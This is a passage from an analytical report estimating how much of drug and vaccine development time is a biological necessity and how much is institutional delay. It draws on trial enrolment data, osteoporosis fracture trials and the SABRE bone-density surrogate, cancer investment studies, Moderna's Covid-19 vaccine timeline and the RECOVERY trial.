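These figures allow a rough breakdown of a ten-year development programme. If a company runs three trials one after another, one for each phase, and each takes 16.3 months to enrol, enrolment takes 49 months in total. Another 20 months of gaps brings the total to 69 months out of 120, or 57%.

| Part of the programme | Months | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment in three trials | 49 | 41% |
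| Gaps between trials | 20 | 17% |
| FDA review | 10 | 8% |
| Everything else, including follow-up | 41 | 34% |
| Total | 120 | 100% |

Enrolment and follow-up overlap, although the table shows them as separate. By the time the last participant joins a trial with 24 weeks of follow-up, most of the others have finished. Biological observation therefore goes on throughout enrolment, but it doesn't delay the end of the trial during that period. If the company could enrol everyone on the first day, it would save the full 16.3 months but still have to wait 24 weeks.

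Assuming three equal trials is also a simplification. A phase 1 trial with 50 volunteers can fill much faster than a phase 3 trial with 1,000 patients, and companies often run several trials in one phase. Sertkaya and Berger assume two each in phases 1 and 2 and three in phase 3. Some trials run at the same time, and a phase may start before the previous one has finished.

Sertkaya and Berger's figures, which rest partly on older data, show how much this overlap matters:

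| Stage | Average length | Time until the next stage starts |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 27.8 months | 16.6 months |
| Phase 2 | 34.0 months | 27.2 months |
| Phase 3 | 38.0 months | 25.9 months |
| FDA review | 16.2 months | 16.2 months (to approval) |
| Sum | 116.0 months | 85.9 months |

The stages add up to nearly ten years, but the time from the first trial to approval is only a little over seven because the stages overlap by 30 months. A company that overlaps its phases this way would save less than the full 49 months by enrolling instantly, because some of its enrolment doesn't delay approval.

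The gaps between trial phases contain useful work as well as idle time. The company needs an analysis of the phase 2 results before it can choose a dose for phase 3, and a hurried decision could send a bad drug into a large trial. Faster analysis would shorten the gap, but skipping the analysis would weaken the evidence.

Finally, the ten-year median covers only drugs that won approval, while the enrolment figure also includes trials of drugs that later failed. If trials of failed drugs tend to enrol patients more slowly, for instance because doctors have less confidence in the drugs, the account overstates enrolment time for the successful ones. The 120 months also exclude time spent on failed drugs, though a company may go through several before it has one to sell.

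### Why trials are slow to find patients

Enrolment takes the largest share of the time, so how much of the delay nature imposes depends heavily on whether trials lack patients, lack hospitals, or are slowed by paperwork and narrow entry rules.

Rare diseases provide the best case for a natural limit on how fast trials can go. The IQVIA Institute's *Global Trends in R&D 2023* (2023) lists difficulty in recruiting patients with rare diseases among the reasons trials had not become shorter since 2017. Brown and colleagues suggest that recruitment, uncertainty about how a rare disease normally progresses, and the possible need to develop new endpoints could help explain the extra 1.5 years that orphan drugs take.

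Later data fit their estimate fairly well. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* gives a median of 7.2 years from first trial to marketing application for orphan drugs approved between mid-2020 and mid-2023. Most of these drugs had benefited from an expedited programme, and Wong and colleagues' median for all such drugs was 6.0 years.

Trials in neuroendocrine tumours, a rare group of cancers, show how hard it is to separate rarity from other causes of slow enrolment. According to *Comparison of Design, Eligibility, and Outcomes of Neuroendocrine Neoplasm Trials*, the median phase 3 trial had about 143 patients, and the median enrolment rate was five a month. At that rate, a trial takes more than 28 months to fill. The fastest phase 3 trial enrolled 25 patients a month, five times the median. Some of these tumours are more common than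 others, so not every trial could have matched that pace, but the size of the difference suggests that many of the slower trials had not reached every suitable patient.

For common diseases, a shortage of hospitals is a more likely cause. Aitken (2024), in *Evolution of drug development*, reports that between 2013 and 2023 the average number of participants in a trial rose by 32%, while the number of sites fell by 9%. Each site therefore had to find about 45% more people. In Welsh and colleagues' sample, the ten trials with the newest data at publication tended to have more centres than the ten with the oldest. But most of the fast trials involved hepatitis C or Ebola and had little or no follow-up, so the extra centres can't fully explain their speed.

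Adding hospitals also has diminishing returns. The Paris hospital opened many trials in which it never enrolled a child, and each of those trials still needed a contract and trained staff. A sponsor gains more from one hospital that sees many suitable patients than from several that might see one. Hospitals can compete for patients if several companies are testing drugs for the same disease.

Eligibility criteria, the rules about who may join a trial, can make recruiting patients with a common disease as slow as recruiting patients with a rare one. If a hospital sees ten patients a month, the criteria exclude eight, and half of the rest agree to take part, the hospital enrols one patient a month. If the criteria excluded only six, it would enrol two, and the trial would fill twice as fast.

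Aitken reports that the number of eligibility criteria also grew by 32% between 2013 and 2023. But criteria can't explain why enrolment time rose again in 2025. According to IQVIA's *Therapeutic areas driving clinical trial growth* (2026), trials that year had fewer criteria and slightly fewer participants.

Some narrow criteria even save time. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* reports that the clinical phase took a median of 58.8 months for cancer drugs developed for patients with a particular biological marker and 93.5 months for other cancer drugs. Patients with the right marker are harder to find, but if the drug works much better in them, a smaller trial can show that it works. Loosening those criteria would change the research question. A company could loosen a criterion it had merely copied from an earlier trial without changing the question,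 and any time saved that way would count as institutional delay.

None of these studies measures how many months of enrolment each cause adds. To find out, a sponsor would have to run similar trials with different numbers of hospitals or different criteria, and few would pay for that.

### Nature's share: a low and a high estimate

The low estimate assumes a common disease, enough hospitals to enrol everyone at once, and no waiting between trials or for the regulator. The company still runs the three phases in order and keeps the same endpoints. If phase 1 needs a month of observation, and phases 2 and 3 each need the 24 weeks that Zhang and colleagues found for pivotal trials, the biological minimum is about 12 months, or 10% of a ten-year programme.

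This estimate could be too low, because Zhang and colleagues measured the time to the main test of whether a drug works, and a company may have to follow some patients longer to look for side effects. But part of the 24 weeks may not be a natural delay. For trials that wait for events such as tumour growth, Zhang and colleagues used the median follow-up time, and a larger trial could have collected the same number of events sooner.

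The high estimate counts all 41 months of "everything else" in the account as biological, which makes nature's share 34%. This is probably too high for a common disease, since those months also include checking the data and writing the application. A drug that needs three months of observation in phase 1 and a full year in each of the later phases would need only 27 months of observation, or 23%. Elexacaftor completed all its trials and its review in 34 months, so its biological minimum must have been shorter.

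Both estimates leave enrolment out of nature's share, which would be wrong for a disease so rare that every suitable hospital is already taking part. If phase 3 enrolment for such a disease takes 28 months, as in the median tumour trial, the whole programme grows to about 132 months and nature's share is between 30% and 52%.

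## Osteoporosis drugs: waiting for fractures or measuring bone density

The typical pivotal trial reaches its main measurement after 24 weeks, but osteoporosis drugs have needed trials that last for years. Osteoporosis makes bones less dense and easier to break, mostly in women after menopause. An X-ray scan can measure a woman's bone mineral density (BMD) in a single visit, but she cares about whether she will break a hip or a vertebra, which may not happen for years, if ever. According to IFP, a think tank that works on science policy, osteoporosis drugs have won approval since the mid-1990s through large trials that count fractures. This standard created a natural delay, because researchers have to wait for fractures to happen.

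### Why counting fractures takes so long

According to Teslo, such a trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Most participants never break a bone during the trial, so researchers need many people to record enough fractures for a convincing comparison.

Researchers can calculate the number of fractures they need before they start. For two groups of equal size, the formula is:

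D = 4 × (z_α/2 + z_β)² ÷ (ln HR)²

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| D | Number of participants who must have a fracture, counting both groups | The unknown |
| HR | Hazard ratio: the fracture rate on the new drug divided by the rate in the comparison group | 0.7 |
| ln HR | Natural logarithm of the hazard ratio; zero means no effect | −0.357 |
| α | Accepted risk of finding a difference when there is none | 5% |
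| z_α/2 | Point on the standard bell curve with half of α above it | 1.96 |
| β | Accepted risk of missing a real effect of this size; the trial's power is 1 − β | 10% |
| z_β | Point on the same curve with β above it | 1.28 |

The formula compares the drug's effect with the noise in measuring it. When D fractures fall about evenly between two equal groups, the standard error of ln HR (the typical error due to chance) is about 2 ÷ √D. For a 90% chance of a convincing result, the true ln HR must lie 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 standard errors from zero. Solving for D gives the formula, and the example works out at about 330 fractures. ARCH, a trial of the bone-building drug romosozumab, used the same number. Its main analysis was planned for when at least 330 women had broken a bone, not counting spinal fractures without symptoms, according to *Romosozumab or Alendronate for Fracture Prevention in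 Women with Osteoporosis* (2017).

The time a trial takes to reach the required number of fractures depends on how many people take part and how often they break bones. If 1.7% of participants have a fracture each year, a trial of 10,000 people will have 170 fractures a year and reach 330 in about 1.9 years, while a trial of 5,000 will take about 3.9 years. Both figures assume that everyone joins on the first day. The same arithmetic applies to vaccine trials that count infections.

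The wait grows quickly as the drug's advantage shrinks:

| Hazard ratio | Fractures needed | Wait with 5,000 people | Wait with 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88 | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |
| 0.7 | 330 | 3.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 0.8 | 844 | 9.9 years | 5.0 years |

Good existing drugs therefore make the next one harder to test. IFP reports that Mary Bouxsein, a professor of orthopaedic surgery at Harvard, made this point in 2008. Researchers have also become reluctant to give a placebo to women at high risk of fracture, so some recent trials compare the new drug with an established one. The difference between two effective drugs is usually smaller than the difference between a drug and a placebo.

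Hip fractures are especially dangerous but much rarer than fractures in general. In the placebo-controlled trials pooled in *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD* (Vilaca, Schini and colleagues, 2024), about 1% of participants broke a hip, while 9% had any fracture of the kind ARCH counted. A company that wants to show an effect on hip fractures therefore needs a much larger or longer trial.

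Teslo's figures are towards the top of the range. *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials* gives a typical trial size of 5,000 to 10,000 women, and the FDA (2025) gives a trial length of two to five years. Romosozumab's two main trials had 7,180 and 4,093 participants. Merck's trial of another drug, odanacatib, had more than 16,000 women.

### Buying time with more participants

In the example, enrolling 10,000 participants instead of 5,000 shortens the wait by about two years, so that part of the wait is capacity-limited. If the 10,000-person trial costs $500 million and cost is proportional to enrolment, saving those two years costs an extra $250 million. The actual figure may be lower, because some costs depend on total observation time, which is about 19,400 participant-years in both trials.

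Enrolment also reduces the time saved. Suppose hospitals can recruit 400 women a month. The larger trial then takes 25 months to fill and reaches 330 fractures after about 3.0 years, while the smaller one reaches them after 4.4 years, so the extra women save 1.4 years instead of two. At that rate of recruitment, no trial could reach 330 fractures in less than about 2.8 years, however many women the company was willing to pay for, so going faster would require more hospitals.

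A company can also recruit women who are more likely to break a bone. Everyone in ARCH had already had a fracture of the kind that osteoporosis causes. The researchers planned to wait for the main analysis until there had been 330 fractures and every participant had completed a 24-month visit. At a fracture rate of 1.7% a year, the 4,093 women would have needed 4.7 years to reach 330. By the main analysis, 464 of them had broken a bone, which is so far above 330 that the 24-month visit probably determined the end date. Choosing high-risk women changes the research question slightly, since the result may not apply to women at lower risk.

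### How fluoride discredited bone density

Researchers used bone density as a surrogate endpoint before the 1990s, but it lost much of its credibility after a four-year trial of sodium fluoride in 202 women with osteoporosis. Riggs, O'Fallon and colleagues followed up the trial in *Clinical trial of fluoride therapy in postmenopausal osteoporotic women*. Median density rose by 35% in the lower spine and by 10 to 12% at two sites in the hip. Yet the women on fluoride had no fewer spinal fractures than those on placebo, and they had more fractures elsewhere.

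IFP explains that fluoride had changed the mineral itself, making the bone denser but more brittle. In a 1991 trial of another drug, etidronate, fractures appeared to rise in one group of patients during the third year. The investigators thought this was probably due to chance, and IFP argues that few people would have worried about the result if fluoride hadn't already made them suspicious.

A regulator relying on bone density alone could have approved fluoride. Counting fractures prevented that mistake but delayed every later drug by several years.

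### SABRE: twelve years without a new experiment

In 2013 Bouxsein and other academics began the Study to Advance BMD as a Regulatory Endpoint, or SABRE. The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health and the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research (ASBMR) supported it. The team wanted to know whether the drugs that raised density most had also prevented the most fractures. Companies had measured density in nearly all their osteoporosis trials, so the team didn't have to run a new trial, but it needed the records of individual participants.

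Collecting and analysing the records took until 2018. IFP, which interviewed three of the project's leaders, describes data scattered across companies and research groups. Some datasets had changed owners through mergers or licensing, and the team had to trace them before negotiating their release. It needed one overarching agreement plus a separate contract with each sponsor. IFP says sponsors were generally willing to help, though *Diabetes Mellitus and the Benefit of Antiresorptive Therapy on Fracture Risk* notes that some were unable or unwilling to share their data. The final collection covered 52 trials and 160,000 patients, with data from about 15 companies, according to ASBMR's *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025).

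The team then applied to the FDA's Biomarker Qualification Program. Congress had established this route in 2016 so that once the agency accepted a measurement for a particular use, any company could adopt it without negotiating again. An application has three stages:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The team submits a letter of intent |
| 2022 | The FDA accepts its qualification plan |
| August 2023 | The team submits the full package of evidence |
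| March 2024 | The FDA promises a ruling within ten months |
| 19 December 2025 | The FDA qualifies hip bone density as a surrogate endpoint |

ASBMR (2024) announced that a ruling was promised within ten months, but it took almost 21. In July 2025, during the review, the agency allowed Entera Bio to use density as the endpoint of its phase 3 trial. Density became the first surrogate endpoint to qualify through the programme, according to Business Wire.

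Biology caused almost none of this twelve-year delay. The team spent about five years obtaining and analysing data, and the FDA's process took more than seven, including the team's own work on each submission. Part of the delay came from limited capacity. The academics ran SABRE alongside their teaching and clinical work, and Dennis Black, one of the leaders, told IFP that more staff would have sped up data collection. Their total budget was about $2 million, or 0.4% of the cost of a single $500 million fracture trial. Any company could use the result once it existed, so none had much reason to fund the work.

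IFP wants the programme to move faster, and its account relies heavily on the people who were waiting. It concedes that the FDA has reason to be careful with a decision that affects every future drug for a disease. But the FDA took 21 months to make a ruling it had promised in 10, and it is hard to see what it gained from the extra time.

SABRE avoided a natural delay only because other researchers had already spent decades counting fractures. Anyone proposing a new surrogate for a slow disease would first have to collect similar data, which IFP expects to take several decades under the current system.

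### How closely density tracks fractures

SABRE's main analyses treat each trial as one data point. For each trial, the team compared the drug's effect on density with its effect on fractures, then fitted a line through the points. The statistic r² is the share of the variation in fracture reduction that the line accounts for. Vilaca and colleagues calculated it for density changes after 12, 18 and 24 months:

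| Type of fracture | r² at 12 months | r² at 18 months | r² at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spine, seen on X-ray | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| All clinical fractures | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Outside the spine | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Hip | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Researchers often treat an r² above 0.65 as strong evidence for a surrogate, although no official threshold exists. By that standard, hip density at 24 months is a good surrogate for spinal fractures but a doubtful one for hip fractures. Hip fractures are so rare that chance makes each trial's result imprecise, which lowers r² even if the underlying relationship is close. IFP points out that diastolic blood pressure, a long-accepted surrogate for stroke, has an r² of only 0.58.

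The 24-month figures come from only 14 or 15 trials, depending on the type of fracture, so they are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.33 to 0.84 for spinal fractures and from 0.02 to 0.65 for hip fractures.

The team also worked out how much a drug must raise density, compared with placebo, before the model predicts with 95% confidence that the drug will prevent any fractures at all. At 24 months the threshold was 1.43% for the spine and 3.07% for the hip. A regulator could set a stricter test, such as a predicted 30% drop in spinal fractures, which would require the drug to raise density by 3.0%.

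### Much smaller trials, but only somewhat shorter ones

Density change can be measured in every participant who has two scans, whereas in the fracture example only 1.7% of participants have a fracture each year. Density trials can therefore be far smaller. IFP estimates that they will need 500 to 1,000 people and cost less than $100 million. *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* (Kawaguchi, 2026) reports that in simulated trials of about 500 people, conclusions from density generally agreed with the fracture results.

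IFP also expects these trials to last less than 18 months, but the FDA qualified the percentage change in total hip density at 24 months. The shorter estimate has some scientific support, since r² was almost as high at 18 months as at 24. However, ten of the trials had not measured density at 18 months, and for those Vilaca and colleagues used the average of the 12- and 24-month values, so the results for 18 and 24 months were bound to be similar. A company may still persuade the FDA to accept an earlier scan, perhaps for a drug that patients take for only a year, but this would require the kind of separate negotiation that the qualification programme was meant to make unnecessary.

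A density trial with a 24-month scan saves a modest amount of time. If hospitals recruit 400 women a month, a 500-person density trial ends after about 25 months, less than a year before the 10,000-person fracture trial and more than two years before the 5,000-person one. Bouxsein was rightly cautious when the FDA announced its decision, predicting that trials would be more affordable and "perhaps quicker".

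Under the new evidence standard, the 24-month wait is a natural delay. Accepting a 12-month scan would halve it, but r² for all clinical fractures would fall from 0.71 to 0.46.

### Whether the new standard would stop another fluoride

IFP responds to the fluoride trial by arguing that the drug's mechanism was exceptional. Fluoride altered the chemistry of bone directly, while nearly all other osteoporosis drugs act on the cells that break bone down or build it up. IFP adds that companies must now show in animals that a drug that improves bone density also strengthens bone, and that fluoride would have failed this test.

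The reply is convincing for drugs that work like those in SABRE's data, but the main analysis doesn't include fluoride. Fluoride would probably have passed on density alone, because it raised density at two hip sites by 10% or more, several times the threshold. The animal tests therefore have to detect whether a drug makes bone brittle. Vilaca and colleagues expect regulators to ask for such tests, and perhaps for bone biopsies from trial participants.

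The evidence is thinner for drugs with new mechanisms. *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis, covered 22 placebo-controlled trials, 17 of them testing drugs that mainly slow the breakdown of bone. Only two of the other five had density measurements at 24 months. Adding those two lowered r² for spinal fractures from 0.78 to 0.73, but two trials among 14 could hardly have changed it much. More reassuringly, odanacatib, which has an unusual mechanism, fell on or close to the regression line. Surrogates have misled regulators in other diseases too, so it would be reasonable to count fractures again for a drug that acts on bone in a wholly new way.

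Small trials are also worse at detecting harm. Merck abandoned odanacatib, which prevented fractures, after an analysis of its very large trial showed a higher risk of stroke. During the first year of ARCH, 2.5% of women on romosozumab had a serious cardiovascular event, compared with 1.9% on the older drug alendronate. In a 500-person trial, that would be about six women versus five, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

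*Rethinking the Appraisal and Approval of Drugs for Fracture Prevention* uses hormone replacement therapy to argue for long trials that measure deaths, hip fractures and serious side effects. Researchers stopped a trial in 16,608 women after 5.2 years. The therapy had reduced hip fractures but increased heart disease, stroke and breast cancer, for a net harm of 19 serious events per 10,000 person-years. In a two-year trial with 250 women on the treatment, researchers would expect about one extra event.

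The FDA accepted bone density as evidence that a drug works, but Kawaguchi stresses that it doesn't replace evidence of safety. If the agency asks companies to check for side effects in several thousand participants, they will save less than the 500-person estimate implies.

### How long trials steer investment

Slow trials can also stop companies from developing a drug. Budish, Roin and Williams looked for this effect in cancer drugs in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015). A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file when they discover a drug, so each extra year of trials leaves one less year to sell it without competition. Managers may also give too little weight to distant profits.

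Researchers can measure the effect in cancer because trials usually have to show that patients live longer. The longer patients survive without the new drug, the longer the trial takes. In one pair of prostate cancer trials, the study of advanced disease took 3 years and the study of early disease took 18. Budish and colleagues counted trials from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 were for cancers that had spread to distant parts of the body, which have a five-year survival rate of about 10%. Just over 6,000 were for cancers that hadn't spread, which have a rate of about 70%. Fewer than 500 tested ways to prevent cancer.

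To check whether early cancers attract fewer trials simply because they are harder to treat or offer a smaller market, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which the FDA has long accepted surrogate endpoints based on blood and bone marrow. These blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with similar survival, or 59 to 78% more after adjusting for market size. Blood cancers with longer survival did not have fewer trials. Where patients die quickly, so that a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as other cancers, which makes it less likely that blood cancers are simply easier to study.

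The 112% figure includes publicly funded trials, although Teslo describes it as extra private investment. About three-quarters of the trials with a known sponsor were publicly funded. Private funders did respond more strongly to long waits. When five-year survival was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 9% fewer public trials and 13% fewer private ones.

Budish and colleagues used the blood cancer comparison to estimate that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23%. They also estimated that US patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the longer waits for other cancers. They valued this loss at $89 billion, but the figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion.

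Osteoporosis seems to fit the pattern. Teslo reports that 84% of phase 3 trials for the disease succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases, yet only two drugs are in late-stage development. The head of the company developing one of them told IFP that a fracture trial would be too expensive for a firm of its size. However, the cancer estimates can't show how much new investment the FDA's decision will bring, because they measure the effect of shorter waits, and measuring bone density mainly makes trials cheaper. Weak demand may also discourage companies. According to IFP, fewer than 15% of patients who have had a fracture receive drug treatment, and few have taken romosozumab, partly because of its price and the warnings about heart risks.

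## Covid-19 vaccines: what the emergency removed and what remained

Vaccine trials count infections, much as osteoporosis trials count fractures. Developing a vaccine normally takes years, but in 2020 governments and companies removed as much institutional delay as they could for Covid-19 vaccines, and the United States authorised two within a year. No other case comes as close to a large-scale removal test, though it is an imperfect one because the emergency changed much more than the rules.

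### Eleven months from sequence to authorisation

The history of Moderna's vaccine is well documented. The vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that instructs a person's cells to make the virus's spike protein, so the immune system learns to recognise it. Most of the dates below come from Moderna's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020), Clinical Trials Arena, MLO's *FDA set to consider EUA for Moderna’s COVID-19 vaccine* (2020) and the FDA's briefing (2020) for its outside advisers.

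| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since sequence | Effect of the emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | Scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence | 0 | Starting point |
| 13 January | Researchers settle the vaccine's design | 3 | Shortened, thanks to earlier research |
| 7 February | Moderna finishes the first batch for use in people | 28 | Overlapped with animal studies |
| 24 February | Moderna ships the batch | 45 | Probably untouched |
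| 16 March | First volunteer receives a dose in phase 1 | 66 | Shortened |
| 29 May | Phase 2 starts | 140 | Overlapped with phase 1 |
| 27 July | Phase 3 starts | 199 | Overlapped with phases 1 and 2 |
| 16 November | Moderna announces the first efficacy result | 311 | Dose interval and wait for infections untouched |
| About 21 November | Typical participant reaches two months of safety follow-up | 316 | Shortened from at least six months |
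| 18 December | FDA grants emergency authorisation | 343 | Shortened |

Much of the time saved came from doing steps at the same time. Moderna began making vaccine for people within days of the sequence's publication, while researchers were still testing it in animals. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that at least half of the six companies the US government supported began phase 1 before finishing some of their animal studies. They could rely partly on data from earlier vaccines made with the same technology, and one company already had more than ten animal toxicity studies of such vaccines.

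Every company that had reached phase 3 by January 2021 started it before phase 1 had ended, but none skipped the early phases. Each first collected safety and antibody data from a small group. Moderna's phase 1 trial began with 45 volunteers and grew to 120, its phase 2 trial had 600, and its phase 3 trial had about 30,400.

Companies also made decisions faster. One told GAO that it might normally spend six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but that the review took three weeks in 2020. If the quicker review was equally thorough, more than five of those six months were institutional delay.

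Some of the haste had drawbacks. One company said it hadn't taken the time to find the lowest effective dose and might be giving people more than they needed, which matters when vaccine is scarce. Moderna and the manufacturer Lonza announced in May that they hoped to make up to a billion doses a year, assuming 50 micrograms per dose. The FDA authorised a dose of 100 micrograms, so the same quantity of mRNA would vaccinate only half as many people.

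Phase 3 also enrolled people quickly. Its 99 American sites enrolled about 30,400 adults in roughly three months, or about 100 per site per month. In the ordinary trials described earlier, a typical centre enrolled fewer than one participant a month. But a trial that needs patients with a particular disease has far fewer people to choose from than a vaccine trial open to most adults.

### Reviewing data as they arrive

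In a rolling review, a regulator examines parts of an application as the company finishes them instead of waiting for the complete file. The FDA reviewed Moderna's vaccine partly in this way. When the company requested authorisation on 30 November, its main analysis covered seven weeks after the second dose for the typical participant. On 7 December the company added data extending this to nine weeks. The FDA authorised the vaccine 18 days after the request, whereas it usually takes six to ten months to review a drug.

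Part of the time saved came from less checking. FDA staff had not verified the final analysis to the same extent as the first one, but judged that the two agreed well enough to support a decision. An emergency authorisation also has a lower legal standard than a licence. The agency must find it reasonable to believe that a product may work, and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. For Covid-19 vaccines, the FDA asked for more than this minimum, including at least one phase 3 trial with clear and compelling results. Moderna still had to provide further manufacturing, efficacy and safety data for a licence.

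### Building factories before the results

Vaccine makers normally finish one stage before they pay for the next. Two companies told GAO that they do this partly to limit their losses, because the later stages cost the most and each stage's results help them decide whether to continue. The wait between stages is institutional, but it saves money when a vaccine fails.

Suppose a factory costs $400 million and takes a year to build, and there is a 50% chance that the vaccine will fail and leave it useless. Building it before the trial results arrive wastes $200 million on average but can bring the first doses forward by up to a year if the vaccine works. A company with an ordinary product might reasonably refuse that gamble, but for a government losing thousands of citizens a day to a pandemic, the chance of earlier doses is worth far more than $200 million.

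The US government took on much of this risk through Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments announced on 15 May 2020. By the end of the year, the departments had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing vaccines. Moderna had won a federal award of up to $483 million in April and signed its agreement with Lonza on 1 May, four weeks before phase 2 began.

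For comparison, *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* puts the normal cost of developing a vaccine at up to $500 million. The $13 billion covered six vaccines and also paid for doses, so it greatly overstates the cost of speeding up development alone.

### How manufacturing scale-up works

A company that can make a few hundred doses for a trial may still be far from making a hundred million. It has to show that a larger process gives the same product every time, and each part of that work has its own sources of delay.

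| Step | What the manufacturer does | Time due to chemistry or biology | Time due to rules, money or scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process development | Finds conditions that give the same product in larger quantities | Reactions or cell growth in each test run | Few engineers or pilot plants |
| Construction | Builds and equips a factory | Very little | Funding, permits, equipment and trained staff |
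| Validation | Makes full-scale batches to prove that the process is consistent | Making each batch | Number of batches the regulator expects |
| Batch testing | Checks identity, strength, purity and contamination | Waiting to see whether microbes grow | Laboratory queues and paperwork |
| Filling and finishing | Seals the product into sterile vials or syringes | Very little | Shortage of filling lines and vials |
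| Stability testing | Stores samples and measures how they deteriorate | The storage time itself | Shelf life the regulator wants to see proved |

The biological part of the delay depends heavily on the type of vaccine. Manufacturers make mRNA in a chemical reaction and can begin as soon as they know the sequence, as *The evolution and future of influenza pandemic preparedness* explains. Many influenza vaccines have to grow in fertilised chicken eggs, and several other Covid-19 vaccines needed living cells, which also take time to grow. Choosing mRNA therefore avoided a wait that no amount of funding could have eliminated for an egg-based vaccine.

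Moderna finished its first clinical batch on 7 February and shipped it 17 days later. Most of the delay was probably due to a standard sterility test, which keeps samples warm for 14 days to see whether anything grows in them. A faster test for microbes might shorten the wait, but using a second laboratory wouldn't.

Stability testing can take much longer, since the direct way to prove that a vaccine lasts six months is to store it for six months. It rarely has to delay a launch, because the samples can sit in a freezer while the trials run. Manufacturers can also extrapolate. In January 2021, GAO listed a shelf life of up to two years at −20°C for the vaccine from Janssen, another of the six companies, though the vaccine was only about a year old. Janssen had used the same technology for an Ebola vaccine, which may have helped it make the estimate.

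Most of the difficulties that companies described to GAO came from scarcity. Too few plants could fill vials, and one manufacturer waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to arrive within a week. The government helped expand factories, sped up visas for technicians who could install foreign equipment, and arranged to lend 16 defence staff to two plants for quality control. It also ordered suppliers to put 18 vaccine contracts ahead of other customers' orders.

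Manufacturing was the main limit on vaccination once the FDA had authorised the first vaccines. In testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (2021), Moderna said it had delivered 17.8 million doses by the end of 2020, enough for 8.9 million people. By late February the total had passed 45 million, and the company hoped to double its monthly deliveries again by April. Operation Warp Speed had aimed for 300 million doses from all its suppliers, with the first available by January. If manufacturers had waited for the trial results before starting production, there would have been hardly any vaccine to give out in December.

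### What the emergency left in place

Participants in Moderna's phase 3 trial received two doses 28 days apart, and researchers counted only cases that began at least 14 days after the second. Even the first volunteer therefore could not contribute a case to the main result for six weeks. Money could not shorten that wait, although a different vaccine might have, since Janssen's needed only one dose.

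The researchers then had to wait for people to fall ill. They planned their final analysis for when 151 participants had developed Covid-19.

| Data up to | Cases with vaccine | Cases with placebo | Total | Estimated efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November | 5 | 90 | 95 | 94.5% |
| 21 November | 11 | 185 | 196 | 94.1% |

The second analysis added 101 cases in two weeks, more than the trial had recorded in the previous two months. More participants had passed the 14-day mark by then, and the American epidemic was growing fast. The trial had also recruited people likely to catch the virus. About 82% had jobs that put them at risk, and a quarter were health workers. Because the vaccine worked so well, the first 95 cases were enough for a convincing result, as the events formula for fracture trials would predict.

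Researchers could have avoided waiting for infections by deliberately exposing vaccinated volunteers to the virus. Such a trial would have answered a narrower question, probably in a small number of young, healthy people, and could have made some of them seriously ill.

The last wait was to check for side effects. The FDA required phase 3 data with a median follow-up of at least two months after the final dose. It reasoned that harms plausibly caused by a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, and that shorter follow-up would provide little evidence of whether protection lasts. According to GAO, an ordinary vaccine application typically includes at least six months of safety data on everyone in the study. The typical participant in Moderna's trial received a second dose around 20 September 2020, so the ordinary standard would have delayed the company's application until at least late March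 2021.

The FDA's requirement of two months of follow-up added little delay. Moderna had its first efficacy result on 16 November, and the typical participant reached two months of follow-up about a week later. Without the requirement, the company might have applied for authorization up to two weeks sooner.

Later evidence supports the decision to accept less follow-up, at least on efficacy. *Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults* reports that the vaccine was still 93.2% effective at the end of the placebo-controlled part of the trial, after a median follow-up of 5.3 months.

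A longer trial would not necessarily have found the rarest harms. Early in the vaccination campaign, US authorities recorded 2.5 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses of Moderna's vaccine. At that rate, the expected number of cases among the roughly 30,000 doses given in the trial was less than 0.1. Most such reactions happen within 15 minutes, so detecting them required vaccinating more people rather than following participants for longer.

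These figures allow a rough estimate of nature's share of the 343 days:

| Wait | Days |
|---|---|
| Sterility test on the first batch | 14 |
| Two doses in phase 1, then two weeks for antibodies to develop | 42 |
| Interval between doses in phase 3 | 28 |
| Two months of follow-up, during which infections accumulate | 61 |
| Total | 145 |

On this estimate, biological waiting accounts for 42% of the eleven months, compared with 10 to 34% of an ordinary ten-year drug programme. The estimate assumes that a large enough trial could have collected its cases during the two months of safety follow-up. The other 198 days went on work such as making the first batch, preparing and enrolling trials, and analysing the results. Some of that work was necessary and would take time under any rules.

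### RECOVERY: a drug trial in a hundred days

Covid-19 also led to an unusually fast trial of treatments. RECOVERY, which the University of Oxford coordinated, tested existing drugs in patients in British hospitals. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team began drafting the protocol on 9 March 2020, submitted it for approval on 13 March and enrolled the first patient on 19 March. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, Martin Landray, one of the trial's leaders, estimated that getting from a protocol to a first patient usually takes at least nine months.

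At the April peak, more than 400 patients a day were joining the trial. The team stopped enrolling patients for dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, on 8 June and announced eight days later that the drug saved lives. The whole project had taken 99 days.

Horby, Lim and colleagues (2020) compared 2,104 patients on dexamethasone with 4,321 who received only the usual care:

| Patients | Died within 28 days on dexamethasone | Died within 28 days with usual care |
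|---|---|---|
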